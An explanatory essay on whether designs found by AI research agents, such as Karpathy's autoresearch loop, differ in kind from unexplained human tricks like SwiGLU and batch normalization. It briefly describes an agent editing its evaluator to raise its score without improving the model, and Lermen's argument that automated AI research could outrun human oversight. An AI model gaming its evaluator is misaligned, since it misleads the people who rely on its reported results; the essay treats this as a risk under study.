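# Whether AI-discovered designs differ in kind from unexplained human tricks

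## What is being compared, and what would count as a difference in kind

Deep learning builds AI systems from neural networks, which are mathematical functions whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. A training program starts the weights at random and adjusts them, example by example, until the network does its task well. People choose nearly everything else, including the network's structure, the rule for adjusting the weights, the data and the length of training. Each of these choices is a design. Many designs are in common use because they improved somebody's results, although nobody has a tested explanation of why they work. One of these unexplained tricks is SwiGLU, a component of many current language models. AI systems now find designs too, and researchers disagree about whether this is something new or a faster version of the old practice.

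### The parts of a design and the loop that finds it

A small example from March 2026 can introduce most of the terms. Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI who now works independently, gave an AI coding agent the training code of a small language model (a network that learns to predict text) and asked it to improve the training. He called the system autoresearch.

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, break any deep learning system into an architecture, a dataset, a task and a learning rule. The architecture is the network written as a formula, f(x; θ), where x is the input, θ stands for all the weights, and f chains together many simple steps. In Karpathy's model, the architecture includes the number of layers and the attention mechanism, which lets the network use earlier words while it processes the current one. Most of the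 steps are weighted sums. Between them, the network applies an activation function, a simple bent curve, to each number separately. A popular one turns every negative number into zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Without activation functions, a hundred layers of weighted sums would be equivalent to a single layer.

The task supplies a number L(θ), the loss, which measures how badly the network does on the data. The learning rule changes the weights to bring the loss down. In its plainest form it reads

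θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η ∇L(θ(t))

Here ∇L, the gradient, points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so the minus sign means a step downhill, and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. The optimizer is the part of the program that carries out this rule, and practical optimizers add refinements such as a memory of earlier steps. A training recipe is the whole training setup. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) counts architecture, data, optimization, schedules, losses, compression and systems work among a recipe's ingredients. A schedule is a plan for changing a setting such as η during training.

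A benchmark is a fixed test with fixed scoring, which lets people compare two recipes on equal terms. Karpathy's score was validation bits per byte, the number of bits the model needs, on average, to encode one byte of text that it did not train on. A lower score is better. techntrek (2026), a personal blog that describes the code, points out that this number does not depend on the model's vocabulary size, so an edit that changes that size still gets a fairly comparable score.

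Automated search runs in a loop. The proposer, here a language model, edits one file, the training script, and may change the depth, the optimizer, the learning-rate schedule or the attention mechanism. The edited script trains a model for five minutes, and a separate program, the evaluator, scores the result. If the score has improved, the agent commits the edit and builds the next proposal on it. Otherwise, it rolls the edit back and tries another. The agent isn't allowed to change the evaluator, because an edit to the scoring code could improve the score without improving the model (such an edit is usually called an exploit). *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) attributes the pattern's success to the score being a single number that either fell or did not.

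*The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026) reports the search volume, or number of candidates the agent tried, as 700 experiments in two days, 20 of which led to improvements. The 20 edits also showed some transfer, meaning they helped on a model that played no part in their selection. When Karpathy applied them all to a larger, though still fairly small, language model, it trained 11% faster. That figure is for all 20 edits together, so finding what each one contributes would require an ablation, which removes one part at a time and measures again.

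The proposals in such a loop are not pure guesswork. In *Rehearse*, Ji and Ding (2026) gave a language model 296 pairs of code changes with the results hidden and asked it to pick the one change in each pair that had improved the metric. On the pairs where their strict-consensus rule returned a verdict, it picked correctly 79.5% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. On their full set of 366 pairs, though, this ability weakened substantially late in the search.

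Researchers can also run the autoresearch loop by hand, without a language model. *HARK Side of Deep Learning* (Gencoglu, van Gils and colleagues, 2019) describes "grad student descent", a pun on gradient descent. A supervisor hands the search to several graduate students, who start from a baseline or the best published system, measure it, and try modifications without a sound hypothesis. When a change yields a small gain, they push further in that direction until they have a publishable result, and then they forge an explanation. Up to that last step, this is autoresearch with a student as the proposer and a much-reused dataset as the evaluator. The students are expected to tell readers why the change works, even if they make up the reason afterwards, while the automated loop can run indefinitely without an explanation. Gencoglu and colleagues write as self-critical insiders and don't count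 how many groups work this way, so their account shows that the hand-run loop exists, but not that it is universal.

### Two kinds of not understanding

"Nobody understands how it works" can mean two things in deep learning, and arguments about machine-found designs often slide from one to the other.

"Unexplained" can mean that nobody knows what a trained network computes. Anyone can inspect the weights of Karpathy's model, but the weights do not readily show why it chose a particular word to finish a sentence. This is the "black box" or interpretability problem. "Unexplained" can also mean that nobody knows why a design choice improves training, as when the agent changes the learning-rate schedule and the score improves, but no one can say why. Hutson (2018) drew this distinction in *Has Artificial Intelligence Become Alchemy?* while reporting on Ali Rahimi, a Google researcher. Rahimi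 had charged that his field practises a form of alchemy, because researchers do not know why some algorithms work and others fail, and have no rigorous criteria for choosing one architecture over another.

Either gap can close while the other stays open. A mathematician might prove why a certain optimizer converges quickly without making the networks it trains any easier to understand. An interpretability researcher might trace exactly how a network does addition and still not know why training was unstable until somebody lowered the learning rate at the start. Simon and colleagues expect two separate sciences, a kind of biology for trained networks and a kind of physics for the training process. They also point out that the equations of training are explicit and that an experimenter can record every weight and gradient. They think training remains unexplained because it is complex, with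 simple pieces that interact in ways nobody can yet follow.

The dispute over AI-found designs concerns the second gap, the missing reasons for design choices. Here, an explanation is an account that correctly predicts when a design will help and when it will fail on new cases. This standard requires more than a plausible paragraph in a paper, but it does not require reading a network's weights. According to Live Science's *Google AI Expert*, Rahimi and his co-authors proposed experimental remedies: judging an algorithm by its parts, deleting the parts one at a time to see whether the program still works, and running basic sanity tests on the results.

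### The two positions

*Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (Lermen, 2026) argues that once AI systems do AI research on their own, each generation designing the next, the risks become "qualitatively different" from those of research by people. First, large numbers of fast agents would write far more than people can read, so human overseers would have to rely on summaries by other AI systems. Second, better AI would do better AI research, so progress would speed up further progress. Lermen says that this "differs in kind" from present growth, in which computing power multiplies but human researchers get no smarter or faster. Third, automation would favour capability research, which has clear scores, over alignment research (the work of making AI systems honest, controllable and predictable), which mostly lacks them. Lermen wants the field to treat these risks as a distinct safety problem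 rather than an extension of current practice.

The three arguments concern the volume, pace and direction of research, and none of them depends on machine-found designs looking different from human ones. Karpathy's run is at most part of what Lermen has in mind because, as Kahn notes, the agent was tuning a much smaller and less sophisticated model, so its discoveries did nothing to improve the agent.

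The view opposed to Lermen's is that researchers have always searched blindly and machines change only the rate. The claim about researchers predates the current tools. LeCun, in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, answered the charge of alchemy by saying that in the history of technology the engineering artifacts have almost always come before the theory. Simon and colleagues give the examples of steam engines, which helped prompt thermodynamics, and airplanes, which helped prompt aerodynamics. They also say that people still train neural networks with methods found "largely through trial and error". This is good evidence that unexplained designs are normal, but weaker evidence that they stay harmless however quickly they are found. LeCun was also defending human inventors, not automated ones.

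In a smaller version of this dispute, some critics of autoresearch told Karpathy that he had rediscovered part of AutoML, the automated tuning of data, architectures and settings that Google, Microsoft and others had used for years. Such searches were already finding architectures, activation functions and optimizers by the time Gencoglu and colleagues wrote in 2019. Karpathy replied that the older architecture searches were "totally useless by comparison", because his used a language model "writing arbitrary code, learning from previous experiments, with access to the internet". He was comparing one automated search with another, and did not address whether either does something that a person with more time could not do.

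Experts divided in a similar way at a July 2025 workshop held by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports that some observers see today's tools as the early stage of a self-improvement loop, while others find them mundane, like the move from machine code to modern programming languages or from paper to spreadsheets. Among the participants with strong views, one group expected rapid progress towards high degrees of automation and very advanced capabilities, and the other expected slower progress and an early plateau.

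Toner and colleagues doubt that new data will settle the matter soon, because each group can explain away evidence against its view. If AI handles a growing share of research tasks, the plateau group can answer that those tasks are unusually easy to describe and grade. The other group can blame a model's struggles with a mouse and keyboard on the software around it. This disagreement is about how far and how fast automation will go, so it does not map neatly onto the one between Lermen and the continuity view. Someone could expect an early plateau and still think that the designs found before it were unlike anything a human would have made. On oversight, the discussion leaned toward Lermen's position, because people would probably get fewer outputs they can read, and less time to review them, if AI did much of the research.

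### Three tests

Lermen uses the phrase "in kind" without defining it. A usable definition is that two things differ in kind when more human effort of the same sort could not close the gap between them; any other difference is one of degree. For designs, this definition can be split into three tests, of origin, product and consequence, which come from neither Lermen nor the CSET workshop.

The test for origin is whether more human effort of the same sort could have produced the design. That effort needs a limit, because people with unlimited patience could write out and try every possible 630-line program, and then no design would count as different. The sensible limit is what a research field could do over some decades. By that standard Karpathy's 20 edits look ordinary, since a researcher who ran ten trials each working day would finish 700 in 14 weeks. This calculation assumes that a person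 would have thought of the same things to try, which is the main point in dispute about origin.

The product test is whether the design itself, regardless of its history, has some property that human tricks lack. A fair way to apply it would be to give experts a mix of unlabeled human and machine designs and ask them to sort the designs by origin. If they did no better than chance, the machine designs would have no distinguishing property that experts can see. Edits to a short Python script are unlikely to seem strange, whoever wrote them. A design consisting of a million tuned numbers, with no formula behind them, would be more likely to.

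The test of consequence is whether people who use an AI-discovered design can rely on the same checks that sufficed for human tricks. These checks include repeat runs, ablations, fresh test data, scepticism from colleagues, and other groups trying a trick over time and dropping it if it disappoints. The test assumes that these checks used to suffice, but they may not have. Gencoglu and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers built a new test set for CIFAR-10, a widely used image benchmark, and saw accuracy fall by 4 to 15% across several architectures. They take the drop as a sign that the field had been tuning its designs to the old test set, though they also cite later work on another dataset that attributed such drops to slightly harder images in the new sets.

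The tests can give different results because they measure different things. Suppose a search found a short formula that no human research was leading to, and a student could verify it in an afternoon. The formula would differ in kind by origin but not by consequence. The opposite might be true of the million tuned numbers. Enough clerks with enough computers could in principle have produced them, but they would resemble no existing trick, and no reviewer could check them by reading.

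The test of consequences is also the one where a difference in degree alone can change the answer, because any check can reliably handle only so many candidates. Suppose a lab confirms each promising change with a repeat run, and one in a hundred worthless changes passes. A group that tests 50 worthless changes a year will adopt about one by mistake every two years, and somebody will probably catch it later. A search that puts 50,000 through the same check will adopt about 500 a year, even though each may be as simple as anything a student would try.

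A second independent repeat would partly fix this, cutting the 500 to about five, and would need only more computing time. Checks that rely on human attention are harder to scale. Lermen estimates that 10,000 agents would already write about ten thousand times what 1,000 full-time researchers could read. The share of the old checking that needed a person, rather than just computing time, therefore matters more to the third test than how strange the designs are.

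## The case that human researchers were already searching blindly

SwiGLU is the example that supports the continuity view most clearly, because the researcher who introduced it said he could not explain why it works.

### SwiGLU and its missing explanation

The Transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, alternates attention with feed-forward layers. A feed-forward layer takes the list of numbers x that represents one position in the text, computes weighted sums of them, applies an activation function, and then computes weighted sums again. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, writes the standard version as

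FFN(x) = max(xW₁, 0) W₂

W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights, and max(·, 0), which zeroes negative numbers, is the activation function ReLU. The SwiGLU version is

FFN(x) = (Swish(xW) ⊗ xV) W₂, with Swish(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z))

The layer now computes two sets of weighted sums, xW and xV. It puts xW through Swish, a smooth curve that an automated search found in 2017, and then multiplies the two sets together number by number, which is what ⊗ means. The first set acts as a gate on the second. Where a sum in xW is 5, Swish gives about 4.97, which makes the matching number in xV about five times larger. Where the sum is −5, Swish gives about −0.03, which reduces the matching number to almost nothing.

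Dauphin and colleagues had proposed gating in 2016. Shazeer put gates into the Transformer's feed-forward layer and tried several activation functions in them, plus a version with no activation. The gated layers need a third table of weights, so he narrowed them from 3,072 sums to 2,048 to keep the number of weights and the amount of computation the same as in the ungated layers. Every model learned to fill in missing stretches of text. The score is log-perplexity on text held out from training, and lower is better.

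| Layer | Gated? | Log-perplexity after full training |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU (baseline) | no | 1.677 |
| GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU | no | 1.679 |
| Swish | no | 1.683 |
| GLU, the 2016 gate | yes | 1.663 |
| Bilinear, a product with no activation | yes | 1.648 |
| ReGLU, a ReLU gate | yes | 1.645 |
| SwiGLU, a Swish gate | yes | 1.636 |
| GEGLU, a GELU gate | yes | 1.633 |

SwiGLU's lead of 0.041 over the baseline means a perplexity about 4% lower. To measure how much results varied by chance, Shazeer also trained each model four times for an eighth as long. SwiGLU led by 0.053 in those runs, with a standard deviation between runs of at most 0.010. The results on later tasks were noisier. SwiGLU raised the average on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, from 72.76 to 74.56, but its gain on the question-answering test SQuAD was smaller than the usual variation between runs.

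The table also shows that the multiplication matters more than the choice of curve. Swish without a gate did slightly worse than ReLU, and a gate with no activation function beat everything ungated. Shazeer's only explanation for why multiplying helps is a joke at the end of the paper: "we attribute their success, as all else, to divine benevolence." SwiGLU has since become a default part of open language models.

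Part of that gap has closed since. Lyu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers*, give a mathematical account of why gates speed up training. They start from a quantity called the neural tangent kernel, which for two training examples x and x′ is

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)

The neural tangent kernel measures how much a training step on one example changes the network's output on another. Its values for all pairs of examples form a matrix, whose condition number κ is the ratio of its largest eigenvalue to its smallest. This is roughly how many times faster the network learns the fastest-learned pattern in the data than the slowest. After t steps the loss is at most (1 − 1/κ)^t times its starting value, so by this bound a network with κ = 100 needs about ten times as many steps as one with κ = 10. Lyu and colleagues show that a gate multiplies each entry of the matrix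 by approximately x·x′/d, where x and x′ are the two inputs and d is the number of values in each. This factor is close to zero for unrelated inputs, so learning one example interferes less with learning the other. With n training examples, the condition number grows in proportion to n/d without a gate and n/d² with one.

The proof covers two-layer ReLU networks with random inputs and an idealized kind of training, which is far from a full language model. Gates might help by speeding up training or by improving generalization, and Lyu and colleagues tested this on larger networks, including GPT-2. At equal training loss, gated and ungated models did about equally well on new data, so gates apparently make training faster without improving generalization.

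This explanation is partial, since it gives little guidance on which gate to choose. More than six years after Shazeer's remark, researchers are still working out which parts of the one-line formula are necessary. *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) examines whether the gate needs to have no upper limit. Swish keeps growing as its input grows, and earlier work had not isolated whether this matters, so the study compares SwiGLU with a gate that closes again at high values.

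### Batch normalization and its disputed explanation

SwiGLU spread without an explanation. Batch normalization spread with one that later failed a direct test.

Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, began with a theory of why deep networks train slowly. Each layer receives its input from the layers before it, and every training step changes those layers. The average and spread of the incoming numbers therefore keep moving, and the layer has to keep readjusting. Ioffe and Szegedy named this internal covariate shift. Their remedy uses the mini-batch, the small group of examples that the network processes in one training step. For each number x inside the network, they take the mean μ and the variance σ² over the mini-batch and compute

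x̂ = (x − μ) / √(σ² + ε), y = γx̂ + β

The tiny constant ε prevents division by zero. The network learns γ and β along with its other weights, which lets it undo the normalization where that helps. With this normalization added, a leading image classifier reached the same accuracy as before in 14 times fewer training steps.

Three years later, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues wrote in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* (2018) that most deep learning models used the method by default, and that internal covariate shift was still the most widely accepted explanation for its success. They trained three versions of an image network: one without batch normalization, one with it, and one with random noise added right after it. The noise's mean and spread changed at every training step, which restored the shifting that normalization should remove. If steady inputs were the source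 of the benefit, the noisy network should have lost it.

The network with noisy batch normalization trained almost as well as the one with ordinary batch normalization, and much better than the one without it, even though its inputs were less stable than in either. The same amount of noise stopped the network without batch normalization from training at all.

Means and variances may be too narrow a measure of the "shift" in the 2015 account, so Santurkar and colleagues also measured how much a layer's gradient changes when the layers before it update. By this broader measure, networks with batch normalization often had more shift than those without, yet they still trained better.

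Santurkar and colleagues propose that batch normalization works by smoothing the loss. The loss and its gradient then change more gradually as the weights move, so the gradient stays reliable over a longer step and training can use a higher learning rate. If they are right, other kinds of rescaling that smooth the loss should work too, even if they leave the inputs unsteady. The researchers tried several and got comparable performance.

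The smoothing account also has limits. *The Modern Mathematics of Deep Learning* (2021), a survey, says that batch normalization considerably reduces the relevant derivative "in certain situations", for instance when γ is small enough. *Graphs for deep learning representations* (2020) describes a more specific account for residual networks, in which each block's input can also skip past the block. In this account, batch normalization makes the network rely mostly on the skips early in training. Researchers tested this by removing batch normalization and imitating the effect, either with different starting weights or with one extra parameter, and got similar results. Batch normalization is therefore no longer unexplained, but engineers had adopted it almost everywhere before anyone ran the experiment that undermined the original reason for it.

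### Alchemy and graduate student descent

Rahimi made his charge of alchemy in December 2017 while accepting an award with Ben Recht at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference (Synced, 2017). The blog post *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018) points out that alchemists, too, apparently made many significant practical discoveries.

LeCun called the charge insulting and, more importantly, wrong. He cited the history of technology and defended inventing "new tricks" as a goal in its own right, alongside understanding. He argued that the opposite policy had already done harm when the field dropped neural networks for more than ten years. They worked in practice but had no guarantee of converging on a good solution, so the field favoured methods it could prove things about. He compared this to looking for lost car keys under a street light when you know you lost them somewhere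 else.

In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi answered that he did not think the problem was one of theory. He wanted simple experiments and simple theorems that would let researchers pass on what they had learned. He suggested that LeCun had probably become so good at building deep models by running more experiments than almost anyone else, which did not help newcomers.

The two men disagreed less about the facts than the word "alchemy" suggests. Both accepted that researchers were using methods they didn't fully understand, and the continuity view rests mostly on that point. But Rahimi's remark implies that long practice gives people a feel for what will work that they can't easily put into words, and neither man claimed that experienced researchers guess at random.

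Wiktionary defines "graduate student descent" as choosing a system's settings by hand, in an ad hoc way, and credits the phrase to David McAllester. The earliest use it quotes is an April 2011 tweet by Kat Scott, who calls it the "phrase of the day", so she may well have picked it up from someone else. By 2019, Gencoglu and colleagues were using it for the whole search for a publishable result. A dictionary entry is weak evidence of who coined a phrase, and a joke can't establish how common the habit was, but the 2011 tweet does show that people in the field recognized the habit before either SwiGLU or batch normalization existed.

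### How many published changes help elsewhere

If researchers were searching with little idea of what would work, many published changes should help only in the setting where they were found. Narang, Chung and colleagues tested this in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021). They rebuilt more than 40 variants of the Transformer in a single codebase and trained each with the same data and settings as a baseline of 223 million weights. They tested the models on language understanding, summarization, question answering and translation.

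Most of the changes did not meaningfully improve performance. Most of those that did were small (a new activation function, for example), made the model larger or slower, or came from the codebase that Narang and colleagues were using. The Evolved Transformer, a design found by automated evolutionary search, also finished with a higher loss than the baseline.

To check that they had built the variants correctly, Narang and colleagues wrote to the inventors of 12 techniques, and all six who replied confirmed that the new versions were right. Each variant may also have needed its own settings, so they tried 25 further configurations of one, the Universal Transformer. Only two beat the first attempt, and the best brought the loss down from 2.40 to 2.265, still worse than the baseline's 2.182. This one case doesn't show whether tuning would help the other variants, but Narang and colleagues also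 argue that a really useful improvement should not depend on careful tuning.

SwiGLU passed, with a final loss of 1.789 against the baseline's 1.838. This is weaker confirmation than it looks, because Shazeer had developed SwiGLU in the same codebase and also co-wrote the 2021 study.

A newer study from the Chinese company Tencent has much the same result. In *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared 19 other modifications with a baseline of 1.2 billion weights, using average accuracy on 12 benchmarks. Six looked better than the baseline, six looked worse and seven showed no clear difference. But if 19 worthless changes are tested independently at the usual 5% threshold, there is about a 62% chance that at least one will pass. After Zhao and colleagues corrected for this, two improvements were left. One of them, HybridNorm, broke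 down at 3 billion weights in all three attempts.

Zhao and colleagues chose their 19 modifications by hand and did not tune settings for each, so their count is not an estimate for the whole literature. HybridNorm's breakdown followed a pattern that theorists had described in 2020, in which the numbers in deep layers grow out of control if normalization comes after a layer instead of before it. That theory is a full explanation because it can be used to predict where a design is likely to fail. A layer that squares the output of ReLU, with no separate gate, scored slightly higher than the baseline's SwiGLU at equal size, although that lead did not hold after the correction. Squaring ReLU is the same as using a ReLU gate with identical weights on both sides, so the benefit may come from some form of multiplication, with or without a second set of weights.

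### What "blind" means

The psychologist Donald Campbell gave the continuity view its most general form in 1960, in *Blind Variation and Selective Retention in Creative Thought as in Other Knowledge Processes*. He argued that every real gain in knowledge, from biological evolution to scientific discovery, needs a way to produce variations, a consistent way to select among them, and a way to preserve the ones selected. In deep learning, researchers' ideas would supply the variations, a benchmark would select among them, and published papers and shared code would preserve the selected tricks for other groups to use.

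Campbell preferred the word "blind" to "random". Variation is blind if nobody producing a trial already knows that it will succeed, whereas random variation would make every option equally likely, with no pattern from one trial to the next. A radar beam sweeping the sky in a fixed order is blind but not random. Shazeer's run through the familiar activation functions also seems blind, since the paper gives no reason to expect any of them to perform best.

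His definition also required, more strictly, that a new trial not use the direction of the last error. Graduate student descent breaks this rule, because a student who sees a small gain keeps going in the same direction. Campbell argued that in such cases the blind search had moved to another level. People do use shortcuts and educated guesses, he said, but these rest on knowledge gained from earlier blind trials, and beyond that knowledge only blind trials are left.

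This answer protects the account by making it untestable. If every informed guess counts as the product of earlier blindness, no discovery could be evidence against the account, and researchers and machines are alike by definition. A testable version would measure blindness by how much better than chance a proposer's next idea is. Blindness would then be a matter of degree, and people and machines may differ greatly in how blindly they search.

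### Where human search was not blind

Batch normalization shows that human search was not entirely blind. Ioffe and Szegedy's theory turned out to explain poorly why their method worked, but they knew from earlier research that networks train faster on inputs with a steady mean and spread. In their first experiments they computed the normalization outside the training step, and the model blew up. They worked out the cause with a few lines of algebra. Training kept increasing a constant that the normalization then subtracted, so the constant grew without limit while the loss stayed the same. They fixed this by including the normalization in the gradient calculation. Random changes to the code might eventually have produced the same fix, but only after many more failures.

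The poor record of published modifications doesn't show how much such reasoning helps, because Narang and colleagues had no comparison group of random edits. If one random edit in a thousand helps, then a field in which one idea in ten holds up elsewhere is doing much better than chance. Measuring the difference would require an experiment that gives people, random mutation and language models the same budget and evaluator.

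Human researchers also ran few trials, at least within one paper. Shazeer compared eight layers, and SwiGLU's lead was at least five times the variation between repeated runs, so luck is an unlikely explanation. Luck contributes more to the best of 700 noisy scores, as in Karpathy's run, than to the best of eight. But the fair comparison may be with the whole field, in which many groups tested variants on the same few benchmarks and mostly published the successes. The argument that human trials were few therefore depends on a total that nobody knows. If the field tested hundreds of thousands of variants, automated search has mainly brought into one program the trial and error that used to be spread over many laboratories.

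The last difference is that we can ask people for their reasons. Santurkar and colleagues could test internal covariate shift only because Ioffe and Szegedy had published it as their explanation for why batch normalization works. The explanation was mostly wrong, but it was useful because it gave others a claim to test. Shazeer gave his readers no such explanation, and by his own account he had none. Human researchers can therefore offer a testable reason only some of the time. A language model can attach a reason to every edit it proposes, so the comparison depends on whether those reasons predict where a design will fail, and on whether anyone runs the experiments to check.

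## Where the ideas come from: human intuition, random variation and language models

One argument for a difference in kind is that AI-found designs don't come from human intuition, meaning the judgement a researcher has before any results come in. Intuition gives the researcher a reason to try one idea rather than another, and usually a rough guess about where the idea will fail. A colleague who has trouble with the design a year later can also ask the researcher what they had in mind. Intuition can be useful even when it's wrong, as batch normalization showed.

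### Metformin and the chain of human experiment

The computational biologist Matthew Carter makes a version of this argument about science in general in *The Legibility Problem* (2026). His example is metformin, a diabetes drug that millions of people have taken over more than 70 years, although nobody fully understands how it works. Carter points out that people reached it through a long chain of experiments, from herbal remedies to purified compounds to tests on animals and then patients. Findings by AI may have no such chain behind them. He argues that an AI scientist has no intrinsic reason to keep to the concepts people use, just as a chess engine has no intrinsic reason to explain its moves.

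Most of that chain consists of testing. Herbal medicine supplied the idea, but the animal studies and clinical trials are the main reason a doctor can prescribe metformin without knowing its mechanism. A drug proposed by an AI system could go through the same trials. It would lack the first link, the human experience that made somebody look at the plant. That loss is real, but smaller than the comparison first suggests.

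Carter also gives reasons to think that human intuition hinders AI research. He cites Richard Sutton's 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", which observes that AI systems built to exploit computing power have repeatedly beaten systems built around human knowledge. By 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero had taught itself chess from scratch in under four hours and beaten every competitor, human or machine. If the same happens in AI research, removing human intuition would improve the results and make them harder to understand. But AlphaZero learned from the outcomes of its own games, whereas most systems that now design training recipes start with a large amount of human writing.

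### Three kinds of proposer

Whether the argument from missing intuition applies depends on who or what proposed the design. A human researcher can have an intuition in the full sense, though some don't. In random mutation, a program copies a good design, makes a random change, such as swapping one operation for another or deleting a step, and keeps the copy if the score improves. No intuition is involved, because nobody had a reason for that particular change or expected anything from it.

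People still influence a random search by deciding which operations the program may use and how it may combine them. In *ArchEval*, a study of AI agents as designers of computer hardware, Wang, Wan and colleagues (2026) argue that some of the biggest advances lie outside any such set of options. One of their examples is quantization, which stores a network's numbers with fewer bits. They think a search over a narrow, predefined space would not naturally arrive at a new way of framing the problem.

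The third source of ideas is a language model, which is trained on human papers, code and arguments about what works. When it suggests a gate or a gentler start to the learning-rate schedule, it draws on suggestions that people have already made and often explained. The argument that AI-discovered designs differ in kind because no intuition lies behind them therefore fits random mutation much better than language models.

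Some systems, such as *EvoTreeNAD* (2026), keep the structure of an evolutionary search but have a language model write the new candidates. The model's prompt can include earlier architectures with their code, training logs and scores. The model must produce several clearly distinct designs, including careful refinements, exploratory changes and simplifications. It can use the record of how a parent design failed to decide what to change, so its mutations are not random.

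### How far agents depart from human designs

If language models inherit their ideas from people, their designs should resemble human ones. Yang, Yang and colleagues (August 2026) measured this resemblance on six open-ended machine learning tasks in *When AI Designs AI*. They collected 327 human reference entries with papers and available code. For each task, language-model agents sorted the steps of the human methods into modules, which are design choices that each method makes in its own way, such as the loss function. Human experts corrected the scheme until they were satisfied.

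Each method then becomes a list of choices, one per module. The distance between an agent's method a and the set H of human methods is

d(a, H) = min over h in H of Σᵥ 1[xᵥ(a) ≠ xᵥ(h)]

Here xᵥ(a) is the choice that method a makes in module v, and 1[…] equals 1 when the two choices differ and 0 when they match. The distance is the number of modules in which the agent's method differs from the most similar human method. Suppose an image classifier has four modules: a pretrained network, a way of cropping pictures, a loss function and a way of combining predictions. If an agent copies a published classifier but changes the loss function, its method is at distance 1. If an agent's method makes a new choice within an existing module, the coders add that choice to the list. If the modules cannot describe the method, the coders class it as outside the space.

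Yang and colleagues tested six agents. Three were Claude Code running different language models (Claude Opus 4.8, DeepSeek 4 Pro and GLM 5.2), and the others were Codex, Gemini CLI and MLEvolve, a research system for discovering machine learning algorithms. Each agent worked on each task twice, once with the human papers and code and once without, for a total of 72 configurations. The table gives the best result from any of them.

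| Task | Human references | Measure | Best human result | Best agent result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming bird species in photographs | 44 | accuracy, higher is better | 0.9310 | 0.9355 |
| Labelling emotions in text | 24 | F1, higher is better | 0.5518 | 0.5635 |
| Classifying papers in a citation network | 81 | accuracy, higher is better | 0.7803 | 0.7709 |
| Predicting links between proteins | 27 | Hits@100, higher is better | 0.7655 | 0.6488 |
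| Forecasting readings from an electricity transformer | 76 | squared error, lower is better | 0.3748 | 0.5047 |
| Forecasting weather measurements | 75 | squared error, lower is better | 0.2170 | 0.2070 |

Ten of the 72 configurations matched or beat the best human result, eight of them on the emotion task. The best method in each of the ten used an ensemble, an old technique that gains a little accuracy by combining the predictions of several models.

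The agents' designs were mostly familiar. Of their methods, 45.3% matched a human method in every module, and 73.7% differed from the nearest human method in at most one module. Only 23 methods (3.2%) fell outside the space, and none of them ranked in the top quarter for its task. If those 23 had been ranked at random, the chance of none reaching the top quarter would be about 1 in 750. The evidence is weaker than that figure suggests, because one agent can submit several versions of the same bad idea, so the 23 are not independent.

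The agents also seem to have drawn this human knowledge from their weights rather than looking it up. Five of the six could search the internet, but they searched for existing methods in only 2 of their 60 configurations. When Yang and colleagues supplied references, the agents opened 5.4% of them. The references improved the result in 20 of the 36 matched comparisons and worsened it in 15, so they had no clear benefit.

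### MLEvolve and the limits of the study

MLEvolve departed furthest from human designs. Only 16.4% of its methods were within one module of a human method, and 57.2% differed in three or more modules. For the other agents, between 68.1% and 98.8% of methods were within one module. MLEvolve also had the worst average rank of the six agents.

MLEvolve and Codex both use GPT 5.5, so they start with the same training on human text. Their designs differ in how closely they follow human work, and that difference must come from the software around the model, which controls what the model sees, how it revises a design and which designs it builds on. A language model's training therefore doesn't fully determine how closely its proposals follow human work.

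The poor ranking is weaker evidence that departing from human designs hurts, because MLEvolve also lacked internet access and may be a worse search program for reasons unrelated to novelty. Without references, it still beat the best human result on the emotion task. The best weather forecast came from a different agent, Claude Code with GLM 5.2. It was three modules away from the nearest human method, and its error was about 5% lower than the human record. This shows that an agent can depart from human designs and outperform them, although one success isn't enough to show that distance is useful.

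The budget may also have favoured familiar methods. Each configuration had up to 24 hours on a single V100, a graphics processor from 2017, and could submit at most ten solutions. An unfamiliar design often needs repairs before it works, as batch normalization did, so an agent with ten attempts has good reason to start with something known to work. The agents' successive solutions in a configuration covered a median of only 3.5 distinct designs, so agents used many of their attempts to adjust a design they had already tried.

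*AIRA_2* (2026) gives some idea of what agents might gain from more time. Its agent system reached a mean percentile rank of 81.5% on a set of machine learning competitions after 24 hours and 83.1% after 72 hours, so tripling the time raised scores only slightly. The extra time might have a larger effect on how unusual the designs are, which the scores don't measure. Newer language models have also come out since Yang and colleagues ran their tests, so the percentages they reported describe one group of agents rather than a permanent limit.

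The measurement has two weaknesses. Its modules come from human methods, so a coder may put an unfamiliar step into the nearest human category. Language models did most of the coding, and experts checked a sample. The coding also ignores settings such as the learning rate and minor differences in code, so two methods at distance 0 can still perform very differently.

A more serious gap is the lack of a human baseline. The 45.3% compares agents with people, but it doesn't measure how often a new human method matches an earlier human method in every module. SwiGLU is a gate from 2016 with a different activation function, placed in an existing layer. On this scale it would probably be at distance 1 from earlier work, or at 0 if the coders treated activation functions as a detail. If most human papers are equally close to their predecessors, the agents are behaving like ordinary researchers.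 Applying Yang and colleagues' coding scheme to the human methods in order of publication could provide the baseline.

### One novel design in 72 submissions

ArchEval reached a similar result with computer components rather than neural networks. In six of its challenges, agents had to write the code for a mechanism inside a processor, such as the rule that predicts which way a program will branch. Four agents attempted each challenge with three levels of support, producing 72 submissions. A submission counted as novel if it did more than combine up to three known policies and tune their settings.

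The only one that met that standard was a rule for a cache, the small, fast memory that a processor uses for data it may soon need again. When the cache is full, the usual rule removes the data the processor used least recently. The novel rule instead scrambled several addresses into a pseudo-random number and used it to choose what to remove, with two further rules added. It achieved 0.91 times the performance of the usual rule. Wang and colleagues explain that it did worse because it discarded the information about recent use that makes the usual rule work.

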